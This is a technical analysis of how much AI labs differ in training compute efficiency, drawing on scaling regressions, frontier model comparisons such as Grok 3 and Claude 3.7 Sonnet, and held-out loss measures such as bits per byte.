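The same equation converts a difference in score between two models into a compute factor. Suppose two labs use equal compute and their models score 80 and 70 percent after the correction for guessing. The log-odds are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386 and ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847, a difference of 0.54. Dividing by 0.789 gives 0.683, and

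10^0.683 ≈ 4.8

The lab with the weaker model would need about 4.8 times as much compute to catch up if it kept its own methods. The factor is 5.1 if 80 and 70 are the scores before the correction.

The same ten-point gain takes a larger increase in compute near the top of the scale. Going from 40 to 50 percent takes 3.3 times the compute, while going from 80 to 90 percent takes about 11 times.

The factor is also very sensitive to the slope. The standard error of β_c is 0.19, and the 95 percent interval puts the factor for the gap between 70 and 80 percent anywhere from 2.9 to 20. Among major developers' larger models the slope is only 0.467, which gives a factor of about 14, because a lab that gains less from extra compute needs more of it to make up for a difference in method. This slope is probably more relevant to frontier labs, although it comes from just 61 models and depends on doubtful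 compute figures for the closed ones. A figure such as 4.8 is therefore much less precise than it looks, and a ten-point gap on MMLU-Pro between two frontier models is evidence of a compute multiplier somewhere between 3 and 20.

### What "80 to 90 percent at the frontier" measures

*3 Questions* (2026), MIT FutureTech's own summary, gives as the main finding that scale alone explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. The paper's abstract instead refers to 80 to 90 percent of "performance differences", which sounds like a statement about competing labs. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported that access to computing power drives the rapid improvement of language models more than any company's secret techniques do.

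The percentage is a share of one model's score. Mertens and colleagues took the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last, GPT-4.5. For each, they added the effects of scale, period and developer to the residual, all in log-odds, and calculated scale's share of the total, which was 77 percent for Llama 2 70B and 88 percent for GPT-4.5.

Calculating such a share requires a starting amount of compute, since a model with no compute has no meaningful log-odds. The published shares are consistent with a starting point of about 10^18 FLOP, roughly the smallest amount in the data. A higher starting point gives a lower share, and GPT-4.5's would be 73 percent if counted from 10^24 FLOP.

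If the two earlier models with scores of 80 and 70 percent were each trained with 10^26 FLOP, the same method would attribute about 76 percent of the better model's score and 81 percent of the weaker one's to scale. It would attribute none of the ten-point difference to scale, because both models used the same compute. Scale's share of each score can be high whatever the gap between rivals. It is high here mostly because both labs used many orders of magnitude more compute than the smallest models in the sample did.

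The researchers also directly compare the two top models, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, which comes closer to measuring progress over time. The score rose from 30.2 percent for Llama 2 70B to 84.6 percent for GPT-4.5, or by 2.5 in log-odds. In their calculation, scale contributed +2.9, shared progress +0.7, the developer effect +0.3 and the residual −1.3. Scale alone would more than explain the improvement, but this result depends on how much compute OpenAI used for GPT-4.5.

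### The compute figure for GPT-4.5

The study puts Llama 2 70B at 10^23.9 FLOP and GPT-4.5 at 10^27.6 (about 4 × 10^27), or about 5,000 times as much. The researchers took parameter and token counts for 16 models, mostly closed, from LifeArchitect.ai's *Models Table*, a catalogue whose figures for closed models are estimates. They acknowledge that these estimates are very uncertain. The catalogue lists GPT-4.5 at 5.4 trillion parameters. At that size, OpenAI would have had to train it on about 120 trillion tokens to reach 4 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly eight times as many tokens as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

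The figure of 4 × 10^27 FLOP is implausible given the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. Even 100,000 H100s, each running at 40 percent utilisation of 10^15 operations per second, would need more than three years to reach that figure. Transformer extended the trend of earlier GPT models to get 10^27 FLOP for the pretraining of GPT-5, and used that number to illustrate how extreme such a model would have been.

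Epoch AI's list of large models gives a much lower figure for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which would be about 80 times Llama 2 70B's compute. But this figure, like the one for GPT-4o, seems to come from benchmark scores, so it can't be used to test efficiency either. The estimates of chips and training time are better evidence. They give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP if both are at the low end and 5.7 × 10^26 if both are at the high end.

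The next table shows how each value changes the frontier result if the regression's coefficients stay the same.

| Compute for GPT-4.5 (FLOP) | Multiple of Llama 2 70B | Contribution of scale to the 2.5 gain | Scale's share of GPT-4.5's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^27 (the study) | 5,000 | 2.9 | 88% |
| 5.7 × 10^26 (hardware, high) | 720 | 2.3 | 80% |
| 1.2 × 10^26 (hardware, low) | 160 | 1.7 | 74% |
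| 6.4 × 10^25 (Epoch AI's list) | 80 | 1.5 | 72% |

With the hardware estimates, scale would still be the largest single contributor, but it would explain about 70 to 90 percent of the gain instead of more than all of it, and its share would no longer be clearly above Llama 2 70B's 77 percent. The researchers also found that GPT-4.5 is less efficient relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B is relative to Meta's, which would still hold with the hardware estimates, but by a smaller margin. If GPT-4.5 was trained with 4 × 10^27 FLOP, it does only about as well as the regression would predict from a quarter of that compute, but at any of the lower values it does better than predicted.

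Overstating the compute of closed models makes their developers look less efficient than they are. It probably also makes the slope for large models too flat, because it places the best models too far to the right on a chart of score against compute. Correcting this properly would therefore require new figures for all 16 models and a new regression.

The researchers did repeat the analysis without those 16, and scale still appeared to dominate. In that version the last top model is DeepSeek-V3, with a score of 73.2 percent and compute of 10^25.8 FLOP. This figure appears to count all of the model's parameters. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with some 685 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule with active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a nineteenth of the study's figure. Scale then contributes about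 0.5 to the gain since Llama 2 70B, not 1.5. The scores imply a total gain of 1.8, so scale would explain only about a quarter of it. (The paper gives the total as 2.5, apparently carried over from the comparison with GPT-4.5, and its listed parts add up to 1.2.)

This error also lowers DeepSeek's developer factor. If DeepSeek's other mixture-of-experts models have the same problem, the true factor must be above 2.3, and how far above depends on how many of its entries are mixture-of-experts models.

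### Why Microsoft and Nvidia come out on top

Microsoft's best-known models from these years are the phi series, most of which have 14 billion parameters or fewer. The company trained them largely on carefully filtered web pages and synthetic text written by larger models. Phi's 6ND figure excludes the compute those larger models used, which accounts for some of the 60-fold advantage. Textbook-like training text probably also helps more on exams such as MMLU-Pro than on other tasks.

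The study can't separate these explanations, but its regression on larger models limits how far the factor applies. Microsoft's lead over DeepSeek falls from about 27-fold in the full sample to 1.3-fold among larger models. Correcting DeepSeek's compute would probably put DeepSeek ahead. These data show little sign that whatever made the phi models efficient would cut a frontier lab's compute by a factor of 60. Mertens and colleagues found that developers with larger models tended to be less efficient, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

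Nvidia's result has a similar weakness. The smallest model from a major developer to reach 15 percent on MMLU-Pro is Nvidia's Minitron 4B, with 10^21.4 FLOP. The first model to pass that score, Google's Flan-UL2, used 10^23.1, so the researchers report a 50-fold fall in the compute required. But Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining what remained on about 94 billion tokens. The retraining alone accounts for the 10^21.4 FLOP. Training the original model on 8 trillion tokens took about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, six times Flan-UL2's compute. A developer that already has a suitable large model can make a small one with little additional compute, but this example does not show a 50-fold saving for a developer starting from nothing.

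### What a constant factor leaves out

The regression estimates one factor per developer for the whole two and a half years, because there were too few models per developer to estimate changes over time. If a lab was ordinary in 2023 and far ahead by 2025, its factor falls somewhere in between, and the change over time goes into the residuals of its individual models.

The factor also has to be the same at every scale, although some techniques help more in larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in one of 10^25. A constant factor for a lab that uses the technique would be too high for its small models and too low for its large ones. This is a serious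 limitation for frontier labs, because their large models matter most, even though they may have many small ones.

The sample also leaves out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because the researchers had no data on the compute these models use when answering. With these models included, scale remained the largest factor at the frontier but was less dominant. Reasoning models have become standard among leading labs since March 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) roughly estimates that the new post-training methods allow about ten times less pretraining for the same performance. That is more than the 7.5-fold gain from shared progress over the whole period the sample covers.

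The same article gives a reason to doubt that compute drove frontier progress even before then. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, while the largest models' compute grew fivefold each year. The models with the most compute were often not the best. A comparison from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 can easily miss this because each endpoint is a single model, and GPT-4.5 was exceptionally large for its time.

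### The best attainable score

In a parallel study, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) followed open-weight models for a further year, with releases up to March 2026. They used about 5,000 models already on public leaderboards and tested 2,400 more. They estimated how high a score developers can reach from a given amount of pretraining compute, but did not estimate developer effects. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve that 98 percent of models should fall on or below. At 10^24 FLOP, the curves give 56 percent on MMLU-Pro and 54 percent on MATH Level 5.

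To test whether the curves move over time, curves fitted to models from one period were checked against models from the next. For MMLU-Pro and three other benchmarks, the share of newer models below the old curve stayed within two percentage points of the expected 98%. This agrees with the MIT regression, which showed a lack of shared progress after mid-2024. On mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the old curve, mainly those trained with a lot of compute.

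The two studies are not independent, since both rely largely on the same leaderboard, and both include few frontier models with reliable compute figures. Zhang and colleagues note that the true limit could be higher than their curve if some rare type of model consistently does better at the same compute. Models from a closed lab with unusually good methods would be an example.

Zhang and colleagues find that the best developers of open models at a given level of compute reach about the same MMLU-Pro score from one period to the next, so a developer with an unusually low score has mostly failed to match what others already do. On mathematics, better methods have raised the best attainable score. For a model with 13 billion parameters, they estimate that the best attainable MATH Level 5 score rose from 3 to 94 percent over the period their data covers, while the best attainable MMLU-Pro score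 rose from 15 to 52 percent. These two comparisons hold only the number of parameters constant, so some of the improvement comes from training small models on more tokens, which also takes more compute.

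## Which frontier models used similar compute, and how did they compare?

Frontier models matter most for forecasts, but regressions on hundreds of models include few frontier models with reliable compute figures. The alternative is to compare pairs of frontier models that were released close together and whose compute figures don't come from benchmark scores. Few pairs meet both conditions, but some that do show large differences. The largest is from February 2025, when xAI released a model that scored no better than Anthropic's despite using at least three times as much training compute.

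The table groups models by release date. Except for the 2026 models, the scores and 90 percent intervals come from an edition of Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) that covers models up to December 2025. Most of the compute figures come from Epoch AI's list of large models.

| Group | Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the compute figure | ECI (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
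| 2024 | GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores | 128.3 (117.9 to 130.6) |
| | Llama 3.1 405B | Jul 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Published parameters and tokens | 127.7 (114.7 to 131.0) |
| | GLM-4-Plus | 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores | No score |
| | Grok-2 | Dec 2024 | 3.0 × 10^25 | Hardware, training time, xAI's statements | 130.4 (122.0 to 131.9) |
| Early 2025 | Grok 3 | Feb 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26, perhaps 3 × 10^26 | Hardware, xAI's statements | 138.7 (134.5 to 140.6) |
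| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 (1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26) | Anthropic's comments on cost | 141.6 (138.1 to 143.5) |
| | GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | 1.2 to 5.7 × 10^26 | Estimated chips and training time | 137.2 (131.4 to 139.3) |
| Mid-2025 | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 (5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26) | Comparison with related models | 143.1 (139.8 to 145.1) |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Jun 2025 | No figure | | 146.2 (143.7 to 149.4) |
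| | Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 | Estimated chip-hours | 147.4 (144.6 to 150.0) |
| | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | Jul 2025 | Pretraining below 1.3 × 10^25 | Active parameters, generous token count | 145.3 (142.0 to 147.8) |
| | GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | Less than GPT-4.5 | Epoch AI's analysis | 150 (fixed) |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | Perhaps 1.7 to 3.2 × 10^26 | Guess from hardware | 154.0 (151.5 to 158.4) |
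| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | Perhaps 7 × 10^25 | Nesov's revised guess | 149.9 (146.6 to 152.6) |
| 2026 | Most Claude models | 2026 | Below 10^26 | Anthropic's statement | Various |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2026 | Perhaps 3 × 10^26 or more | Forum guesses for related models | 164 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | Only a loose upper limit | OpenAI's total chips | 166 |

### How to read the gaps

The best score on the index has recently risen by about 1.2 points a month, so a model released three months after another should score about 3.5 points higher even if its developer is no more efficient than others were at the time. This correction is somewhat too large, because part of the rise comes from growing compute. It also doesn't suit older models, because Epoch AI found that progress sped up by about 90 percent in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models began to spread.

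It also helps to know how many points extra compute is worth when the method stays the same. Meta released three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same day, and they give a rough answer:

| Llama 3.1 model | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 115.5 |
| 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 125.1 |
| 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 127.7 |

Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters took nearly nine times the compute and added 9.6 points, while going from 70 to 405 billion took six times the compute and added only 2.7. At those rates, a tenfold increase in compute would add about 10 points in the smaller size range and 3 or 4 in the larger one. Both estimates are rough because the intervals around the scores are more than 13 points wide. Even so, a gap of 2 or 3 points between frontier models may correspond to a large difference in effective compute.

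### The 2024 argument from Llama 3.1 405B

Meta described in detail how it trained Llama 3.1 405B, and its methods were conservative. The model came close to the leaders while using about as much compute as outsiders believed the leaders used. In late 2024, some commentators on AI forums concluded that OpenAI and Google probably had no secret methods that were many times more compute-efficient, because such methods should have put their models far ahead of Meta's. Even one participant who expected large algorithmic gains in the future agreed that the leaders' private methods seemed at most twice as compute-efficient as published ones.

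The argument was partly a reply to the claim that algorithmic improvements since 2017 add up to a thousandfold saving in compute. If that were true, someone should have been able to match Llama 3.1 405B with roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOP, for about $300,000. Several competent teams without large clusters had good reason to try, but none had done it. A likely explanation is that many techniques that save compute in small runs save less in large ones, or that their savings overlap.

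Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reached a similar view based on Hunyuan-Large, an open-weight model with 52 billion active parameters from the Chinese company Tencent. He estimated its training compute at between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP and saw compute as the only key difference between it and Western frontier models.

The argument works well against a thousandfold saving but is much weaker against a threefold or fivefold lead. The compute figures for GPT-4o and GLM-4-Plus, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, are imputed from benchmark scores, so they can't be used to test the labs' efficiency. Imputed figures also rank models inconsistently. Gemini 1.5 Pro scores 132.3, four points above GPT-4o, but its imputed compute is less than half of GPT-4o's. Based on the hardware available to OpenAI by early 2024, one guess is that GPT-4o used nearly 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which would make OpenAI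 less efficient than Meta.

Two rivals of Llama 3.1 405B have compute estimates with some independent basis. xAI trained Grok-2 with about a fifth less compute than Llama, and it scores 2.7 points higher. But Epoch AI dates the tested version to December 2024, nearly five months after Llama 3.1 came out, and general progress over that time would explain more than a 2.7-point gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out a month before Llama 3.1 and scores 130. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic probably used 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train it. The interval for Llama's score runs up to 131.0, so the two models could be tied. Neither comparison shows a clear difference in efficiency.

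However, a lab whose model is nearly tied with another's could still have a large lead in compute efficiency. Meta's 70-billion-parameter model used a sixth of the compute of its 405-billion-parameter model and scores within 3 points of it. A rival with a compute multiplier of 6 relative to Meta might therefore be only 3 points ahead at the same compute.

Later models showed that Meta's method was well short of the best available. Two months after Llama 3.1, Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B, trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. It scores 129.3, which is 1.5 points above Llama 3.1 405B and 4.2 points above Llama 3.1 70B. The 70B model took nearly the same compute as Qwen2.5-72B, and two months of general progress explain only about half of the 4.2-point gap. The compute figures are reliable, but the scores are less so, and the interval for Qwen2.5-72B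 is 119.8 to 131.6. DeepSeek-V3 followed in December with less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, and its March 2025 version scores 136.5.

These were open-weight models, so they don't prove that any lab had secret methods. They do weaken the inference that a lab whose model was no better than Llama had no better methods than Meta. OpenAI's o1 is better evidence of a private advance. It came out in December 2024 and scores 142.3, over 14 points above Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built it on a base model at least as capable as GPT-4o. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason before answering, which set it apart. A comparison of ordinary chat models could not have revealed this kind of method.

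### Three models from February 2025

xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a major model in February 2025, and the differences in compute are unusually large. Grok 3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI probably also used more than that for GPT-4.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed below 10^26 by Anthropic's own account, and its central estimate is only a third of that limit.

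Claude 3.7 Sonnet still has the highest score of the three, 2.9 points above Grok 3 and 4.5 above GPT-4.5. Anthropic also keeps an internal version of the index that includes unpublished benchmarks. On that version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 140 and GPT-4.5 scores 137, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

Grok 3 used more training compute than Claude even under pessimistic assumptions. Epoch AI classes its estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 3 as High-precision, but the estimate may be too high. xAI claimed to have used ten times as much compute as for Grok-2, which would be about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. With that figure, and with Claude at its upper limit of 10^26 FLOP, Grok 3 would still have used three times as much compute. On the central estimates, it used almost 14 times as much. The comparison with GPT-4.5 is less clear, because GPT-4.5 would have used only 1.2 times as much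 compute as Claude if OpenAI's compute was at the low end of the range and Anthropic's at the high end.

Reasoning effort complicates both comparisons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was tested with up to 64,000 reasoning tokens, while GPT-4.5 and the version of Grok 3 in the index answer without reasoning first. xAI's smaller Grok-3 mini, which reasons first, scores 140.7, two points above Grok 3. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet allows a fairer comparison because it also answers without reasoning first. It scores 134.1, 4.6 points below Grok 3.

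If this version took about as much compute as the first one, xAI used between 8 and 46 times as much for Grok 3. Judging by the Llama models, that should be worth between 3 and 17 points. The actual gap is near the bottom of that range, even though Grok 3 also had the advantage of four months of general progress. So even without reasoning, xAI probably got less from its compute than Anthropic did, but the evidence is much weaker than the headline comparison suggests.

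GPT-4.5 scores 3.1 points higher than the same Claude model on the index. But Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse than the Claude model at coding and saw this as a disaster.

DeepSeek-V3 also answers directly, and its March 2025 version scored only 2.2 points below Grok 3 with roughly a hundredth of the compute. Judging by the Llama models, a compute gap that large would be worth at least 7 points. Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 scored nearly the same and may have used similar amounts of compute, so comparing them provides no evidence that xAI was less efficient than OpenAI.

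### Grok 4 and its contemporaries

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. A year later, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. In its analysis of the resources behind the model, Epoch AI estimates 246 million H100-hours, which would cost about $490 million at rental prices. The estimate rests on details of Grok 3's training and assumptions about how much xAI scaled up from there, and Epoch AI warns that the company's statements were often vague. At 40 percent utilisation with 16-bit numbers, that many hours would give 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Reaching 5 × 10^26 would take about 56 percent utilisation, or some training with 8-bit numbers.

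xAI's own description of the run doesn't fit easily with both of Epoch AI's figures. The company spent as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, according to TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier, posting record benchmark scores* (2025), a news summary. Its launch presentation also suggested that Grok 4 had as much pretraining as Grok 3. If Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, Grok 4 would then be at about 9 × 10^26, near the figure of 10^27 that Transformer calls dubious. If Grok 3 took 3 × 10^26, Grok 4 would be at 6 × 10^26, much closer to Epoch AI's estimate. Equal spending doesn't have to mean equal FLOP, since chips usually do fewer operations per hour in reinforcement learning. A cautious lower figure for Grok 4 is 3.5 × 10^26.

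Grok 4 had a clear lead on some benchmarks. It scored 44.4 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, while the next model scored 26.9 percent. It also scored 100 percent on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for high-school students. TBPN Digest takes the perfect score as a sign that the questions had leaked into the training data. A lead the size of the one on Humanity's Last Exam can come from better training, but also from letting a model use tools or make several attempts in parallel.

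Grok 4 looks more ordinary across many benchmarks. Transformer reports that xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the publication that xAI had tried to "brute force their way to a result". The scores support the evaluators' view for GPT-5, but not for Opus 4.

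GPT-5 scored 2.6 points higher than Grok 4, but it came out a month later, which accounts for 1.2 of those points. Grok 4's interval ends at 149.95, just below GPT-5's fixed score of 150, so the difference in capability is probably real, though small. The difference in compute is less certain. Epoch AI (2025) concluded that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5's compute was at the low end of its estimated range, GPT-5 took less than 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, about a third of the cautious figure for Grok 4. At the high end, GPT-5 could have taken as much as Grok 4. OpenAI probably used compute more efficiently than xAI, but the compute estimates are too rough to be sure.

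Grok 4 scores 4.4 points higher than Claude Opus 4, or 2.5 after correcting for the seven weeks between them. On the central estimates, xAI used 3.3 times as much compute as Anthropic. Based on the Llama comparison, that should add about 2 to 5 points, so xAI got roughly the gain expected from using more compute with equally good methods. The popular claim that Anthropic matched Grok 4 with less compute is wrong for this model. Opus 4 beat Grok 3 by 4.3 points, but its compute figure is speculative and the two models again differ in post-training.

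Gemini 2.5 Pro scores about a point below Grok 4 and came out three weeks earlier, so the two are level. Epoch AI has no compute figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so their efficiency can't be compared. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum discussion, offers a different explanation for why the 2025 models were so close. It describes Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and especially GPT-5 as smaller than the best size for the compute leading labs had in 2024, which was about 10 to 25 times what GPT-4 used. In this account, Opus 4 was larger but got relatively little reinforcement learning. If this is right, the scores partly reflect how each lab divided its compute between model size, data and post-training.

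The most lopsided comparison is between Grok 4 and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, an open-weight model that Alibaba released 16 days later. The Qwen model has 22 billion active parameters, as its name indicates. Even if Alibaba used 100 trillion training tokens, over six times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, the 6ND rule gives only 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, excluding reinforcement learning. If half of Grok 4's compute was pretraining, as xAI's description implies, xAI used at least 13 times as much compute for that stage. The Qwen model is 2.2 points behind Grok 4. Both models reason before they answer, so this comparison avoids the main weakness of the one between Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

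### Comparing labs in 2026

Anthropic's limit of 10^26 FLOP can show an advantage over a rival only if the rival's minimum compute is also known, and the size of a company's computing stock gives only a maximum. From power figures that OpenAI disclosed, Epoch AI estimates that the company had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, which together could do about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days at 40 percent utilisation. OpenAI also needs chips to serve customers and run experiments, so GPT-6 Astra may have used far less. Data-centre size likewise gives only a maximum for Google's Gemini 4, Meta's Muse Spark and the later versions of Grok 4.

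The largest companies could certainly have done a training run above 10^26 FLOP. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that the largest site could complete more than 20 runs of that size in a month. Twenty of them come to about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, so that site could reach 10^26 in about a week. Epoch AI also extrapolated from past trends that around 30 notable models would be above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and it would be surprising if none of Claude's main rivals were among them. But Anthropic mostly stayed below 10^26 even though it could also have afforded larger runs, so a lab's ability to pay is a poor guide to how much compute it used.

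Before Anthropic's disclosure, one outside guess put both Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro at 8 to 15 times GPT-4's compute, or 1.7 to 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Vladimir Nesov's revised guess for the later Opus 4 models is about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. If outsiders overestimated Anthropic's compute by reasoning from hardware, they may have overestimated Google's in the same way. If the guess for Google and Nesov's revised guess are both right, Google used 2 to 4 times as much compute as Anthropic and got a model 4.1 points better, a gap that extra compute alone could explain.

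The Claude models most likely to be below 10^26 FLOP also weren't clearly the best models of their time. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi reports that the writer Ramez Naam put Anthropic's internal scores on the same scale as Epoch AI's and found that Claude models had consistently been well below OpenAI's until Mythos moved narrowly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that the analysis is meaningful. Thezvi accepts the comparison but thinks the index tests some of Claude's relative weaknesses.

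According to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Mythos may have taken about 10^27 FLOP, roughly what the long-run trend would predict. Nesov uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the related Fable 5 in an example. Either figure would put these models outside the group that Anthropic's statement covers. There is therefore no reliable compute figure for either GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.1, which Astra leads by two points on the general index.

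GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 may be the best candidates for a future comparison. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), a review of the industry's second quarter, describes them as widely considered equal. Nesov believes Opus 4.7 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. If OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.5 took several times that much, it would strongly support Anthropic's claim to train more efficiently than its rivals.

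Second Thoughts also argues that Meta, xAI and Google spent on the scale of the two leaders without getting comparable results. Its evidence is mostly about products, such as an informal survey of preferred AI coding tools in which fewer than one percent of respondents chose Gemini. However, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score on the December 2025 index. Spending and user opinions can't replace compute figures, because spending covers much more than the training of released models and opinions change with each release. In November 2026, thezvi described feedback on the new Gemini Neon as remarkably positive (*AI #196*). About a week later, thezvi still preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to the newer GPT-6.2 Astra for most work (*AI #197*).

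### Which comparisons survive the errors

In four of these comparisons, the difference in compute is too large for errors in the estimates to explain:

| Less compute | More compute | Compute ratio | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3.1 405B | About 5 | +1.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Grok 3 | At least 3, probably more | +2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | Grok 3 | About 100 | −2.2 |
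| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | Grok 4 | At least 13 for pretraining | −2.2 |

A positive difference means that the model with less compute scored higher, which happened in all four comparisons. This is partly a result of the method, because when the model with more compute scores higher, we can't tell which lab was more efficient without knowing how much the extra compute raised the score. The lower-scoring models also came from only two labs, Meta once and xAI three times.

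Three of the four winners are open-weight models from Chinese companies. Their scores may be somewhat inflated if the developers tuned them to well-known benchmarks, and their compute figures exclude any larger models whose outputs they learned from. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the fourth, doesn't have these problems, but it reasoned before answering and Grok 3 didn't. The evidence that labs can differ by a factor of three or more is still good, but the exact size and cause of each difference are uncertain. No comparison among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google passes the same test. The closest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet against GPT-4.5, favours Anthropic.

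## Is the difference already there after pretraining?

One lab's finished model may be better than another's because the lab built a better base model in pretraining, or because it improved a similar base model more in post-training. The finished models' benchmark scores can't show which happened. Held-out loss can partly show it, because it measures how well the base model predicts text it hasn't seen. If two base models have the same loss on the same text, the difference between the finished models probably arose in post-training. If the better finished model also started from a better base model, at least some of its lead came from pretraining.

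Labs treated these losses as trade secrets until November 2026, when OpenAI released its own. Microsoft and Anthropic soon followed. OpenAI's figures suggest that most of its progress between 2023 and 2025 came after pretraining. Only OpenAI and Microsoft have reported losses on the same text, and Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's technology.

### Log-perplexity and bits per byte

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity, the usual form of held-out loss, is

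L = −(1/t) × Σ ln p(x_i | all earlier tokens)

where t is the number of tokens in the test text and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The unit is nats per token, because the logarithm is natural. Perplexity is e^L. At a log-perplexity of 0.82, the model gives the correct token a probability of about 44 percent on (geometric) average. A model that predicts better can also compress text into fewer bits. At a log-perplexity of 0.91, 1,000 tokens take about 1,310 bits, and at 0.82 they take about 1,180.

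The average is per token, so it depends on how the tokenizer cuts up the text. A tokenizer with longer tokens leaves the model fewer predictions to make, but each one is harder. Two models can therefore predict a document equally well and have different log-perplexities. Dividing by the length of the text in bytes removes this effect:

bits per byte = L / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

A log-perplexity of 0.82 nats per token is 0.82 / (0.693 × 4) ≈ 0.30 bits per byte with 4 bytes per token, and about 0.34 with 3.5. The model with the shorter tokens would need a log-perplexity of about 0.72 to match the other model's 0.82. That 0.10 difference is slightly larger than the gap between GPT-4, at about 0.91 on OpenAI's test, and Microsoft's 2026 base model, at 0.819.

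In a statement quoted by thezvi, Microsoft's AI head, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that labs report bits per byte for this reason. Labs would also have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

### Open-weight models on one scale

Outsiders can measure the loss of any open-weight base model. For their Weighted Perplexity Benchmark, Taylor and McCoy measured 18 models on WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles. They multiplied each model's log-perplexity by the number of tokens its tokenizer produced and divided by the number that Llama 3's tokenizer produced. This spreads every model's total loss over the same number of tokens, so it ranks models in the same order as bits per byte would. The table shows some of the resulting perplexities, where lower is better.

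| Model | Tokens compared with Llama 3 | Perplexity before adjustment | Perplexity after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 2.82 | 2.82 |
| DeepSeek V2 | +5.7% | 3.98 | 4.30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +2.1% | 4.74 | 4.90 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | +13.8% | 4.10 | 4.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 6.40 | 6.40 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 8.08 | 8.08 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.2% | 8.84 | 8.81 |

The adjustment reverses the ranking of Mixtral 8x7B and Gemma 3 27B. Mixtral seemed clearly better only because its tokenizer cuts text into smaller pieces.

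These figures allow a rough comparison of two labs at similar compute. DeepSeek trained V2 with 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1.4 times the compute of Llama 3.1 8B, and V2 has a much lower perplexity. A straight line between Meta's 8B and 70B models, on logarithmic scales, suggests that Meta would have needed about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP to match V2. By this measure, DeepSeek got about twice as much from its pretraining compute. Part of the difference arises because Meta trained a small model for a very long time to save on running costs.

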